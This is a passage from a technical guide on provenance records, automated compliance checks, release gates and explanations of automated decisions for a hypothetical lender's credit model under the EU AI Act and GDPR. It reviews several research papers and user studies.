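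A review can end without replacing the model. For M7, the faulty month affects 2,000 of 40,000 rows. Beck could correct the incomes in those rows, retrain the model and count how many decisions change.

### Missing links and the third outcome

When a query finds nothing, either the event did not happen or nobody recorded it. The approval query also depends on complete records. If R17's record did not name a trainer, the filter would exclude nobody, and Beck could approve his own model, provided the lender also listed him as a validator.

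The remedy is to allow three outcomes and to define a pass as strictly as a failure. For the postcode rule:

- M7 fails if any path leads to `postcode`.
- M7 passes if every path ends at a column that the lender has marked as an original source, and none of these is `postcode`.
- Otherwise the result is unknown.

| Recorded sources of `area_default_rate` | Result if absence counts as compliance | Result with three outcomes |
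|---|---|---|
| `postcode` and `defaulted` | Fail | Fail |
| None | Pass | Unknown |
| `defaulted` only | Pass | Pass, wrongly |

The last row could come from a tool that leaves out grouping columns when it reads SQL. To avoid this error, each preparation step needs a field for whether its list of sources is complete, and the check should return "unknown" if the list is incomplete.

How a check treats missing column links matters more across many models. Suppose that 250 of the lender's 400 models have complete column links, and 10 of these fail the postcode rule. If the check passes models with missing links, the lender reports that 97.5% of its models pass. If it marks those models as unknown, 60% pass, 2.5% fail and 37.5% are unknown. Under the first method, a team could also improve its score by deleting links.

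Lineage records in real projects often omit inputs. In *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026) studied 38,083 commits from 714 public projects that use DVC. Each project lists the inputs to every stage, and DVC reuses a stage's earlier result if none of the listed inputs has changed. They analysed the code for inputs missing from these lists. In 3.3% of commits, DVC's rule would have reused a result even though the code or settings behind it had changed, and 31% of the projects had this problem at some point. Evaluation stages were the most affected.

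This could happen to M7 if the test script imports a file that calculates accuracy and nobody lists that file as an input. If someone then corrected an error in the file, the record would still show the old accuracy of 0.88 as current.

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla inspected 40 of the cases by hand and confirmed 36. The true rate may be higher, because their analysis cannot find files that a script opens through a computed path. However, a bank may be more careful than the average public project. A fix that added every file a stage's code imports cut the rate from 3.3% to 0.4% of commits, while the share of stage runs avoided fell only from 83.4% to 81.6%.

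SHACL, W3C's language for constraints on RDF graphs, is suited to rules that require links to be present. *Ontological Knowledge Blocks* (Sharma and Kunkel, 2026) applies it to the decisions of a scheduler that shares computing time between research groups. One constraint reports a violation if two groups' allocations differ by more than a threshold. If an allocation were missing, that constraint's query would return nothing and the decision would pass, so separate constraints require the allocations and the threshold to be present.

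Their rules correctly failed a decision that had no link to a model. Median checking times ranged from about 15 to 62 milliseconds. All seven test cases were handmade, so the results show that the mechanism works but not how many faults it would catch in real records. Sharma and Kunkel also warn that a constraint can apply to nothing in the graph. For example, if the lender's graph called approvals `ex:SignOff`, a constraint on `ex:Approval` would never report a violation.

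### Screening data preparation code

The overlap rule needs links between rows, which most records lack. *Screening Native ML Pipelines with "ArgusEyes"* (Schelter, Grafberger and colleagues, 2022) presented a prototype that creates these links by running the data preparation code. ArgusEyes numbers every input record and attaches to each training or test row the numbers of the records behind it. Software can then compare the numbers attached to the training rows with those attached to the test rows. ArgusEyes works on classification code written with pandas and scikit-learn or Keras, and engineers can set it to run whenever the code changes.

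Training and test rows can share a source record without there being a fault. In the paper's diagram, the code joins two tables, and one record from the second table contributes to both a training row and a test row, which would be normal if that table held facts about postcodes. M7 is similar because the lender should calculate `area_default_rate` for the test rows from D3's outcomes. Every test row would then derive from training records, so the overlap query uses `ex:describes` instead of derivation. Calculating the rates from D4's own outcomes would be a fault, because each test row would then contain part of the answer that M7 has to predict.

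The same row links let the auditor compare M7's accuracy across groups even if the features leave out the group column, since each row leads back to the original application.

Schelter, Guha and Grafberger (2024) describe the method in general terms in *Automated Provenance-Based Screening of ML Data Preparation Pipelines*, as a flow of data from tables to the numerical matrices used in training. They evaluated their system on several example pipelines with real data, which shows that screening can work on realistic code, but not how often it would miss a leak in a lender's own code. Row-level records also grow quickly, and *In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines* (2025) proposes keeping them in memory to query them faster.

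Because the code that produced D4 is missing, none of this shows whether M7 meets the overlap rule. If both tables still exist, the auditor can look for rows with the same values in all nine unchanged features. Many matches would be strong evidence of overlap, but a few could be coincidence.

### Blocking a release

A check has more effect if a failure stops the release. Many companies use a policy engine for this, a program that evaluates rules and returns a decision. The best known is Open Policy Agent (OPA), whose rules are written in a language called Rego. This is the approval rule in Rego with three outcomes:

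```
default approval := "unknown"

approval := "pass" if {
    some a in input.approvals
    a.role == "validator"
    a.person != input.trainer
}

approval := "fail" if {
    count(input.approvals) > 0
    every a in input.approvals { a.person == input.trainer }
}
```

The release software sends OPA the facts about M7 and continues only if the answer is "pass". If the trainer's name is missing, neither condition holds and the answer stays "unknown". The rule works only if Beck has the same identifier in all the lender's systems.

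*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a similar gate that allows, quarantines or blocks each model. The gate quarantines a model with too little evidence until someone has looked at it. This position paper reports no results, but the design is sensible for new models. For a model already in use, such as M7, the lender could set a deadline for finding the missing facts, because switching the model off at once might do more harm.

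The gate can also fail to run. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a tool for recording AI agents that, if OPA isn't installed, refuses direct promotion to production but allows every other request with a warning. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) describes a signature check with a "warn" mode that starts the model whatever the result, and cautions that this mode provides no guarantee of the model's integrity. The lender should therefore test its gate regularly with a model that should fail.

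Mukhopadhyay and Nalla compared three release gates in nine scenarios with manipulated or faulty evidence, such as results from an earlier version of a model. A gate that relied on the software scheduling the checks blocked one, and a gate that verified only signatures blocked three. Their own gate blocked eight because it also checked who had signed, how old the evidence was and whether its hashes matched the model awaiting release. None of the gates blocked the remaining scenario, an undeclared dependency.

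Rerunning some checks at random partly protects against that. If the lender reran 10% of reused checks at each release, a fault present in ten releases would go undetected 35% of the time (0.9^10).

*Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) presents 43 checks for the AI Act, written in Rego and each labelled with the relevant article. Paul and Nandy tested the checks on two companies' systems, an advisory chatbot and a generator of marketing text. On the chatbot, the checks found all eight problems that a manual audit had found, and the work took 18 hours instead of 72. People spent 14 of the 18 hours reviewing the failures.

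Two of the eight problems concerned provenance. A third of the examples used to fine-tune the chatbot had no recorded source. A comparison of hashes also showed that the company had rebuilt the collection of documents the chatbot searches. It had done so without reassessing the risks. The results are encouraging, but they come from two systems, and the paper gives no false-alarm rate.

### Exporting results in OSCAL

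An auditor may want the results in a standard format, such as the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL), which is from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and covers security requirements and the results of checking them. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) adds 16 properties to OSCAL for AI. They include a measure, a threshold, the reason for the threshold, and whether a failure should block training, produce a warning or only be logged.

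One test of the format used a public set of 1,000 loan records and checked five rules. Four of the checks passed. The fifth rule required the rate of favourable outcomes in the worst-off age group to be more than half the rate in the best-off group, but the ratio was 0.286. The software recorded the failure and opened an item for someone to fix.

One of the passes is doubtful. The rule required the ratio between the rates for women and men to be above 0.80, and the results table gives 0.818. But the text gives rates of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men, a ratio of 0.787, which would fail. The paper does not explain the discrepancy between the two ratios, so an auditor should recalculate important figures. The lead author founded the company that develops the software, and nobody else has yet reported a test of it.

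In this software, each result is either "satisfied" or "not satisfied", so the lender would have to export an unknown result as "not satisfied" and give the reason in a comment. A major UK bank has deployed an open-source compliance tool based on OSCAL, though for compliance in general and not specifically for AI models (Miell and Carvalho, 2026, *OSCAL Monthly Workshop Series*).

### Tracing a check back to the law

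A failed query is more useful if the reader can see which law it serves. Nirujan and colleagues describe a 2026 model by Nweke and Yeng that links each legal obligation to a control, an executable check and the evidence that the check produces. If the evidence is missing or nobody can verify it, the model does not go into service. Two of M7's chains might look like this:

| Part | Bias | Test report |
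|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Article 10: examine the data for possible biases | Annex IV: dated and signed test reports |
| Control | No feature may derive from location without written approval | The person responsible signs each report |
| Check | The postcode query | A search for a valid signature and date |
| Evidence | The path to `postcode`, the date and the graph's hash | The signature, or its absence |
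| Result for M7 | Fail | Fail: Beck has not signed |

If the Commission amends Annex IV, the lender can follow these links to find the checks it must rewrite. The link between obligation and control deserves the most scrutiny, because the lender made it. Article 10 does not mention postcodes, and another lender might reasonably choose a different control. Nirujan and colleagues found that people often interpret the same principle differently, and that rules go out of date as laws, models and data change.

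### Interpretability as a list of records

Some requirements have no direct measure, such as the requirement that people be able to interpret a model. Vonderhaar and colleagues divided this one into smaller requirements that software can verify. For their linear regression, the record had to include the data, the preprocessing steps and the final formula. For their second model, a classifier, the selected features and a set of counterfactual explanations replaced the formula. These explanations show how an input would have to change to produce a different output. The researchers consider a model interpretable if its record contains everything on the list.

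The lender could run such a check on M7 in seconds. The researchers used the saved records to reproduce the regression line, which gives the conclusion some support for the regression. For the classifier, they diagrammed how changes in three features affect the output but did not test whether anyone understood the model better. A record could pass the check even if nobody outside the team can follow its preprocessing steps. The check is therefore best used to find missing material before a person judges whether the explanation is clear.

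The experiments also show how a check can fail a record that contains the required information. yProv4ML had no suitable place for the preprocessing steps, so the researchers saved them as model parameters, a choice they call incorrect. They were not labeled as preprocessing steps, so a query for those steps would have found none.

### Duties that need judgement

Several of M7's duties reduce to a rule only in part:

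| Duty | What software can check | What a person has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the documentation for ten years | The dates and whether the files open | Almost nothing |
| Have someone independent review the model | That Adler and Beck are different people | Whether Adler was free to object |
| Use sensitive data for bias checks only if strictly necessary | That a written reason and a deletion date exist | Whether other data would have worked |
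| Train on "sufficiently representative" data | Each group's share of D3 | Which groups matter, and what D3 should represent |

Suppose applicants under 25 make up 6% of D3 and 9% of last year's applicants. D3 fails a rule that limits the difference in any group's share to two percentage points, but passes one that requires at least 1,000 rows per group, because it has 2,400 for this group. Both rules are reasonable, but neither covers the applicants the lender refused, for whom D3 has no outcomes. Buscemi and colleagues list a test for gaps in representation among their methods, but say that many of the Act's provisions must be interpreted case by case.

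Paul and Nandy choose a threshold openly and record the reasons. For a performance measure, they take the level the provider documented and subtract a tolerated drop, but never go below a fixed floor. If M7's documented accuracy is 0.88, the tolerated drop is 0.02 and the floor is 0.80, M7 has to reach 0.86. An auditor who disagrees can then challenge a particular figure.

Even a declared number can be ambiguous. One check reported that a sample of 50 of the chatbot's 12,000 daily answers was far too small to detect a 5% deviation in quality with 95% confidence. Finding at least one bad answer when 5% are bad takes 59 reviews, but estimating the share of bad answers to within five percentage points might take about 385. The rule should specify which of these two aims the sample must meet.

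Online questionnaires about the AI Act are a poor substitute for checking the records. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined 12 such tools in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* and found that they dealt with risk categories more consistently than with data governance or robustness. They consider the tools useful only for early orientation and warn that relying on them may create a false sense of compliance.

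The lender can still connect human judgements to its automatic checks. Adler could write a dated assessment of whether D3 is representative, include the hash of D3, and sign it. Software would check that the assessment exists, its signature is valid, and the hash matches the model's training data. If Beck trained version 8 on newer applications, the hash would no longer match, and the result would be unknown until Adler had assessed the new data.

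## Explaining where a model came from

The postcode query returned `area_default_rate`, which is enough for Beck. But a refused applicant who asks whether her address counted against her needs a sentence explaining what that feature is. The full graph would not help her, since M7's data preparation alone has two million links between rows.

### The loan-decision case study

*Addressing Regulatory Requirements on Explanations for Automated Decisions with Provenance* (Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues, 2020) describes a three-month project that generated such sentences from PROV records. The project brought together computer scientists, lawyers and the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). They invented a lender whose model predicts the chance that a borrower won't repay. The lender's software rejects applications above 50%, approves those below 20% and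 refers the rest to a loan officer, whose decisions the researchers simulated.

In two workshops with ICO experts, the researchers listed questions people might ask, wrote sample answers and worked out which facts the answers needed. They ended up with 13 types of explanation and built eight:

| Types of explanation | Example question | Built? |
|---|---|---|
| Automation; data included; data excluded; data source; accuracy; whether data is up to date | Where did you get this data about me? | Yes |
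| Performance; responsibility | Who chose the data? | Yes |
| Process; ongoing monitoring | When did someone last revalidate the system? | No, because the facts arise outside the software |
| Equal treatment of similar people; discrimination; systematic bias | Was I rejected because of my gender? | No, because experts disagree on the definitions |

Each type of explanation had to serve a requirement in the GDPR. The automation explanation, for example, helps establish whether a decision falls under Article 22, which restricts decisions made without human involvement. The provenance record had to identify the kinds of data, trace a decision back to what influenced it, assign responsibility, and show when each activity took place and what it contributed.

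An explanation consists of a query and a text template. The query extracts a small graph from the full record, and software fills in the template's blanks from that graph and corrects the grammar. One sample answer is that a credit officer, identified as `staff/112`, reviewed the automated recommendation. The query finds the review by its tag, `pl:HumanLedActivity`, so the software could not have produced this answer without that tag.

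The project showed that software can produce these explanations in real time, but the researchers did not test whether applicants understood them. They also could not tell whether human involvement was meaningful. An officer who accepted every recommendation without reading it would leave the same kind of record as the officer in one example, who refused an application that the model had recommended for approval.

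### Selecting and summarising

The lender can tell a regulator how it built and tested M7 with a query that ignores row links and returns the 13 nodes of M7's dataset-level graph. Other questions need particular steps on a path, but a SPARQL path query returns only the path's two ends, as Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design*. For the postcode rule, those ends are M7 and `postcode`, so the applicant's answer would leave out the average. The researchers wrote their own query language, which can also return the relations. For M7, the lender only had to name the middle step in its query, which it did with `?column`.

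A summary can describe repeated steps in one sentence. If Beck tried 39 other settings before R17, the summary could be "Beck trained 40 models on the same table and chose the most accurate". It should include the number of models because a reader needs it to judge the result on D4.

Merging steps can also create a false path. Suppose R16 trained a trial model on a table that still contained `postcode`, while R17 trained M7 on `D3_features`. If the summary merges the two runs into one step called "training", a reader can trace M7 back to the table with postcodes, which R17 never used. The software should merge runs only if the same person ran the same code on the same inputs. It should also check that every path in the summary exists in the full graph.

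### Hiding confidential parts

*A Typology of Explanations for Explainability-by-Design* (Tsakalakis, Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues, 2022) classifies explanations along nine dimensions. One is content, which the organisation marks as disclosed or restricted. In the paper's sample explanations, bank staff learn that a loan applicant scored 715, that the threshold was 750, and what smaller loan the score might have justified. The applicant learns only that the bank declined the loan because of a negative credit history, with a list of three late payments. She can't tell how close her score was to the threshold, even though she is the person who might contest the decision.

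The two samples also label record 70553 differently, as a late payment in the applicant's version and a missed payment in the staff's. Both versions should take such labels from the same stored fact.

Hiding a detail is usually safer than removing a link. The lender could replace `area_default_rate` with "a feature based on location" and keep its link to `postcode`. If it deleted the feature from the graph, the applicant might get a software-generated explanation that her address played no part. The lender can use the salted hashes described earlier for readers who need to verify hidden items later.

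Other people's data may need protection too. If a postcode had only two past applicants, either of them could work out from the average whether the other had defaulted.

### Linking sentences to records

Huynh and colleagues put record identifiers in their sentences and can turn them into links, so a reader can click on a late payment to see the entry behind it. The lender could also store the source of every sentence it sends:

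```
{"text": "Ruth Adler approved M7 on 3 March 2026.",
 "template": "approval, version 2",
 "records": ["approval", "approve", "Ruth_Adler", "M7"],
 "graph_hash": "71d0..."}
```

If someone later corrects the approval date, a search for `approval` finds every letter that contained the old date. The hash identifies which version of the graph the software used.

Templates need wording for missing facts, because a template that skips blanks would not mention that the origin of D4 is unknown. Templates also repeat any errors in the data. A sample letter to parents from Tsakalakis and colleagues gives a school's capacity as 175 places, but the admissions it lists under five criteria add up to 185, an error that checking the total would have caught.

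A language model could write more natural answers and respond to questions nobody anticipated. Huynh and colleagues decided against using one because legally required explanations must be precise, and generated text can be false. Newer models make fewer mistakes, and software can check that every name, date and identifier in their text is in the selected graph. But "Adler trained M7 and Beck approved it" would pass that check even if the graph showed that Beck trained M7 and Adler approved it. For letters to applicants, it makes more sense to have a language model draft the templates once and a person approve them.

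### Three answers about M7

Suppose the lender's record also includes `postcode_rates`, the table of default rates for D3's 800 postcodes, and `A81`, an application that M7 refused. These answers could all come from that record.

To a regulator who asks how the lender built and tested M7:

> M7 predicts whether an applicant will default on a consumer loan (`purpose`). Jonas Beck trained it on 10 February 2026, using 40,000 past applications (`R17`). Before training, a script replaced each postcode with the share of its applicants who defaulted, so location can still affect the score (`prepare`). In a test on 10,000 applications, M7 was right 88% of the time (`test_report`). We have no record of where the test applications came from and cannot show that they were separate from the training data (`D4`). Beck has not signed the test report (`test_report`). Ruth Adler approved M7 on 3 March 2026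 (`approval`).

To a bank that is considering buying M7 and asks what it depends on:

> M7 needs the scikit-learn library (`environment`) and a table of default rates, which we calculated from our own past applicants and which covers only 800 postcodes (`postcode_rates`). We trained M7 on 40,000 of our applications, and our records list no other data or model as a source (`D3`). We can share the definition of a default under a confidentiality agreement (`label_definition`). M7 was 88% accurate in our test, but we do not know where the test data came from (`test_report`, `D4`).

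To a refused applicant who asks which data about her the lender used, and who was responsible:

> Our credit model, M7, scored your application of 30 November 2026 (`A81`). It used your income, the loan amount and seven other details from your form, listed below (`A81_inputs`). It also used the share of past applicants in your postcode who defaulted (`area_default_rate`). It did not use your national identity number (`M7_columns`). The applications we used to build M7 include one you made in 2024 (`D3_row_1207`). We, the lender, are responsible for the decision, which our software made without a member of staff (`A81_decision`). You can ask for a person to review it by writing to us and quoting A81 (`review_policy`).

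The bank's answer is a practical warning that M7 may work poorly for customers who live elsewhere. The bank may also want to ask its own questions. According to *Provenance Data as A First-Class Citizen for Deep Learning Workflow Analyses*, people who use a model can query the graphs from the DLProv capture tool without access to the systems that trained the model.

The answer to the applicant must combine M7's history with the operating log for her application and a row-level link to her earlier loan. The graph associates Beck with the training and Adler with the approval, but the lender decided to use M7 and is accountable for the refusal. So the applicant's template should name the lender, although the regulator's can name staff.

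### Costs and user studies

In the 2022 study, three engineers created explanations for credit card and school place decisions. The 12 sentences about schools took 3.2 working days, or about two hours per sentence. The 34 about credit cards took 29.6 days, or 6.5 hours per sentence, partly because the engineers were still building the software. At those rates, the 20 sentences in the three answers above would take 40 to 130 hours.

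The lender should expect its first set to take longer than two hours. Huynh and colleagues call two hours an upper bound because they had no graphical tools, but the engineers already knew the method, and the estimate excludes the legal analysis and the work of connecting the software to a real decision system.

Tsakalakis and colleagues describe focus groups with eight people from a credit agency and four from a school admissions team. Their feedback was overwhelmingly positive, and everyone thought the explanations went further than their organisation's existing ones. The participants were staff who produce explanations or answer the public's questions, and no applicants or parents took part.

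The best evidence about consumers comes from *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons et al., 2025), which reports an experiment by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) with 8,860 adults. Each participant judged whether five credit decisions about imaginary applicants were correct. Two were correct, and three were wrongful refusals with different causes.

The first group saw all the data available to the algorithm, where it came from and the averages for past applicants, which is close to an explanation from provenance. The other groups saw which features mattered and in which direction, either alone or with sources and averages. One of these groups also saw the algorithm's decision rule. The last three columns show the difference from the first group in percentage points.

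| Measure | Data and sources | Features | Features and sources | Features, sources and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotted incorrect data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Spotted reliance on a single feature | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Spotted that the algorithm ignored a relevant feature | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Judged correctly, all five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Felt confident about challenging errors | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

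People who saw more of the algorithm's logic felt more confident but did worse overall. Belton and colleagues suggest that these participants checked whether the algorithm had followed its logic, not whether the logic was sound. More than 90% of people in every group accepted the correct decisions, so the first group wasn't simply challenging everything.

This is encouraging for explanations like the applicant's letter. However, the experiment had no group without an explanation, so it cannot show how much the list of data and sources helped. The algorithm was also a simple decision tree, and real applicants have more at stake.

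The other studies mostly measured how well people felt they understood. In *Information That Matters* (2024), 24 people questioned an automated decision system, and at least five rated their understanding lower after hearing the answers, which may be a good sign if they had overestimated it before. *Understanding Provenance* (2026) tested explanations of tax-risk predictions on 25 experts, whose understanding averaged 3.34 out of 5. The study calls this moderate to strong, which overstates a score just above the midpoint. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that text from a language model increased people's trust and their perceived understanding of charts about AI decisions. The FCA's results are a good reason to measure both how well people judge decisions and how confident they feel.

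### Decision provenance

M7's history covers only part of the chain of events around a refusal, because some causes and consequences lie outside the lender. For example, a credit agency might supply a wrong debt record that leads M7 to refuse an applicant. If the lender reports the refusal to a shared database, a phone company might see the entry and turn her down too.

In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) propose recording the whole chain from the inputs to a decision, through the decision itself, to its effects on other systems, including those of other organisations. They argue that legal transparency usually concerns who is involved, what happens to the data and what the risks are, more than how an algorithm works internally. Provenance is well suited to providing these facts.

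They also suggest using the records while systems are running, for example to reject data past its expiry date or to alert users when a company starts sending their data to a new advertising network. The paper sets out a concept and does not test a working system. *Towards an accountable Internet of Things* (2021) still described the use of provenance for accountability as an emerging area.

Access is the main obstacle, because each organisation controls its own records. Singh and colleagues suggest that companies could use contracts to require visibility into each other's records. The lender could ask the phone company to keep the identifier `A81` with the refusal and to tell the lender about any decision based on that entry. If the lender later corrected the debt record, it would know whom to notify.

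### Why M7 refused one applicant and not another

Provenance does not explain a model's decisions, though people sometimes claim that it explains the model. If M7 refuses one applicant and accepts another on the same day, their records contain the same model version, training data, people and steps. Only the applicants' details and scores differ, and the graph does not describe how M7's parameters turn those details into a score. Huynh and colleagues treated the model in their loan study as a black box, and Tsakalakis and colleagues could not get its feature weights from their provenance records.

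Column links can overstate what a model uses, because a model may receive data that has no effect on the decision. Huynh and colleagues call this "syntactic usage". For example, the record will list the loan amount as an input even if none of M7's decision trees splits on it.

The record can explain decision steps that follow a written rule. If the lender refuses anyone with a predicted default risk above 20%, and M7 predicted 24% for this applicant, those facts explain the refusal. Explaining why M7 predicted 24% requires a method such as SHAP. The record can identify the exact model file to analyse, and the lender can store the result with the decision.

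The law may require more than provenance. EU consumer credit rules that apply from 20 November 2026 entitle people to a clear explanation of an automated credit assessment, including its logic and risks. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to know the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The letter above covers M7's role and inputs but not the logic behind the score.

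### How much one training row mattered

A row-level link shows that the applicant's 2024 loan was in the training data, but not whether it affected her score. The most direct test is to delete her row, repeat the preparation and training, and score her again. The difference between the scores is the row's influence. One test would take little more than R17's 42 seconds, but training once without each of the 40,000 rows would take about 19 days on one machine. For a large language model, this would take too much computation to be practical.

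Influence functions estimate the change without retraining. If *n* is the number of training rows, deleting one changes a score by approximately

(1/*n*) × *g* · *H*⁻¹ *r*

Here *g* measures how the score responds to small changes in the model's parameters, *r* measures how the deleted row's error responds to them, and *H* describes the curvature of the average training error. The estimate assumes that this average error varies smoothly and that training has minimized it. Decision trees change in jumps, so M7 would need a different method. Large neural networks need further approximations because *H* is too big to compute in full.

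Because of M7's preparation step, deleting one row can also change `area_default_rate` for everyone else in the postcode. A method that starts from `D3_features` would miss this change, but lineage shows which rows to recalculate.

Even exact retraining can mislead if D3 contains two nearly identical applications. Deleting either may change nothing because the other remains, although deleting both would matter. Shapley values address this by averaging a row's effect over many subsets of the data, which takes far more computation. Random variation can also hide small effects. If a new seed moves the applicant's score by 0.01 and deleting her row moves it by 0.001, the lender can't attribute the change to her row without many repeated runs.

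High influence doesn't show that a row's label is wrong or that the lender used the row unlawfully. If the lender adds influence estimates to M7's record, it should mark them as estimates and store the method, settings and seeds with them.
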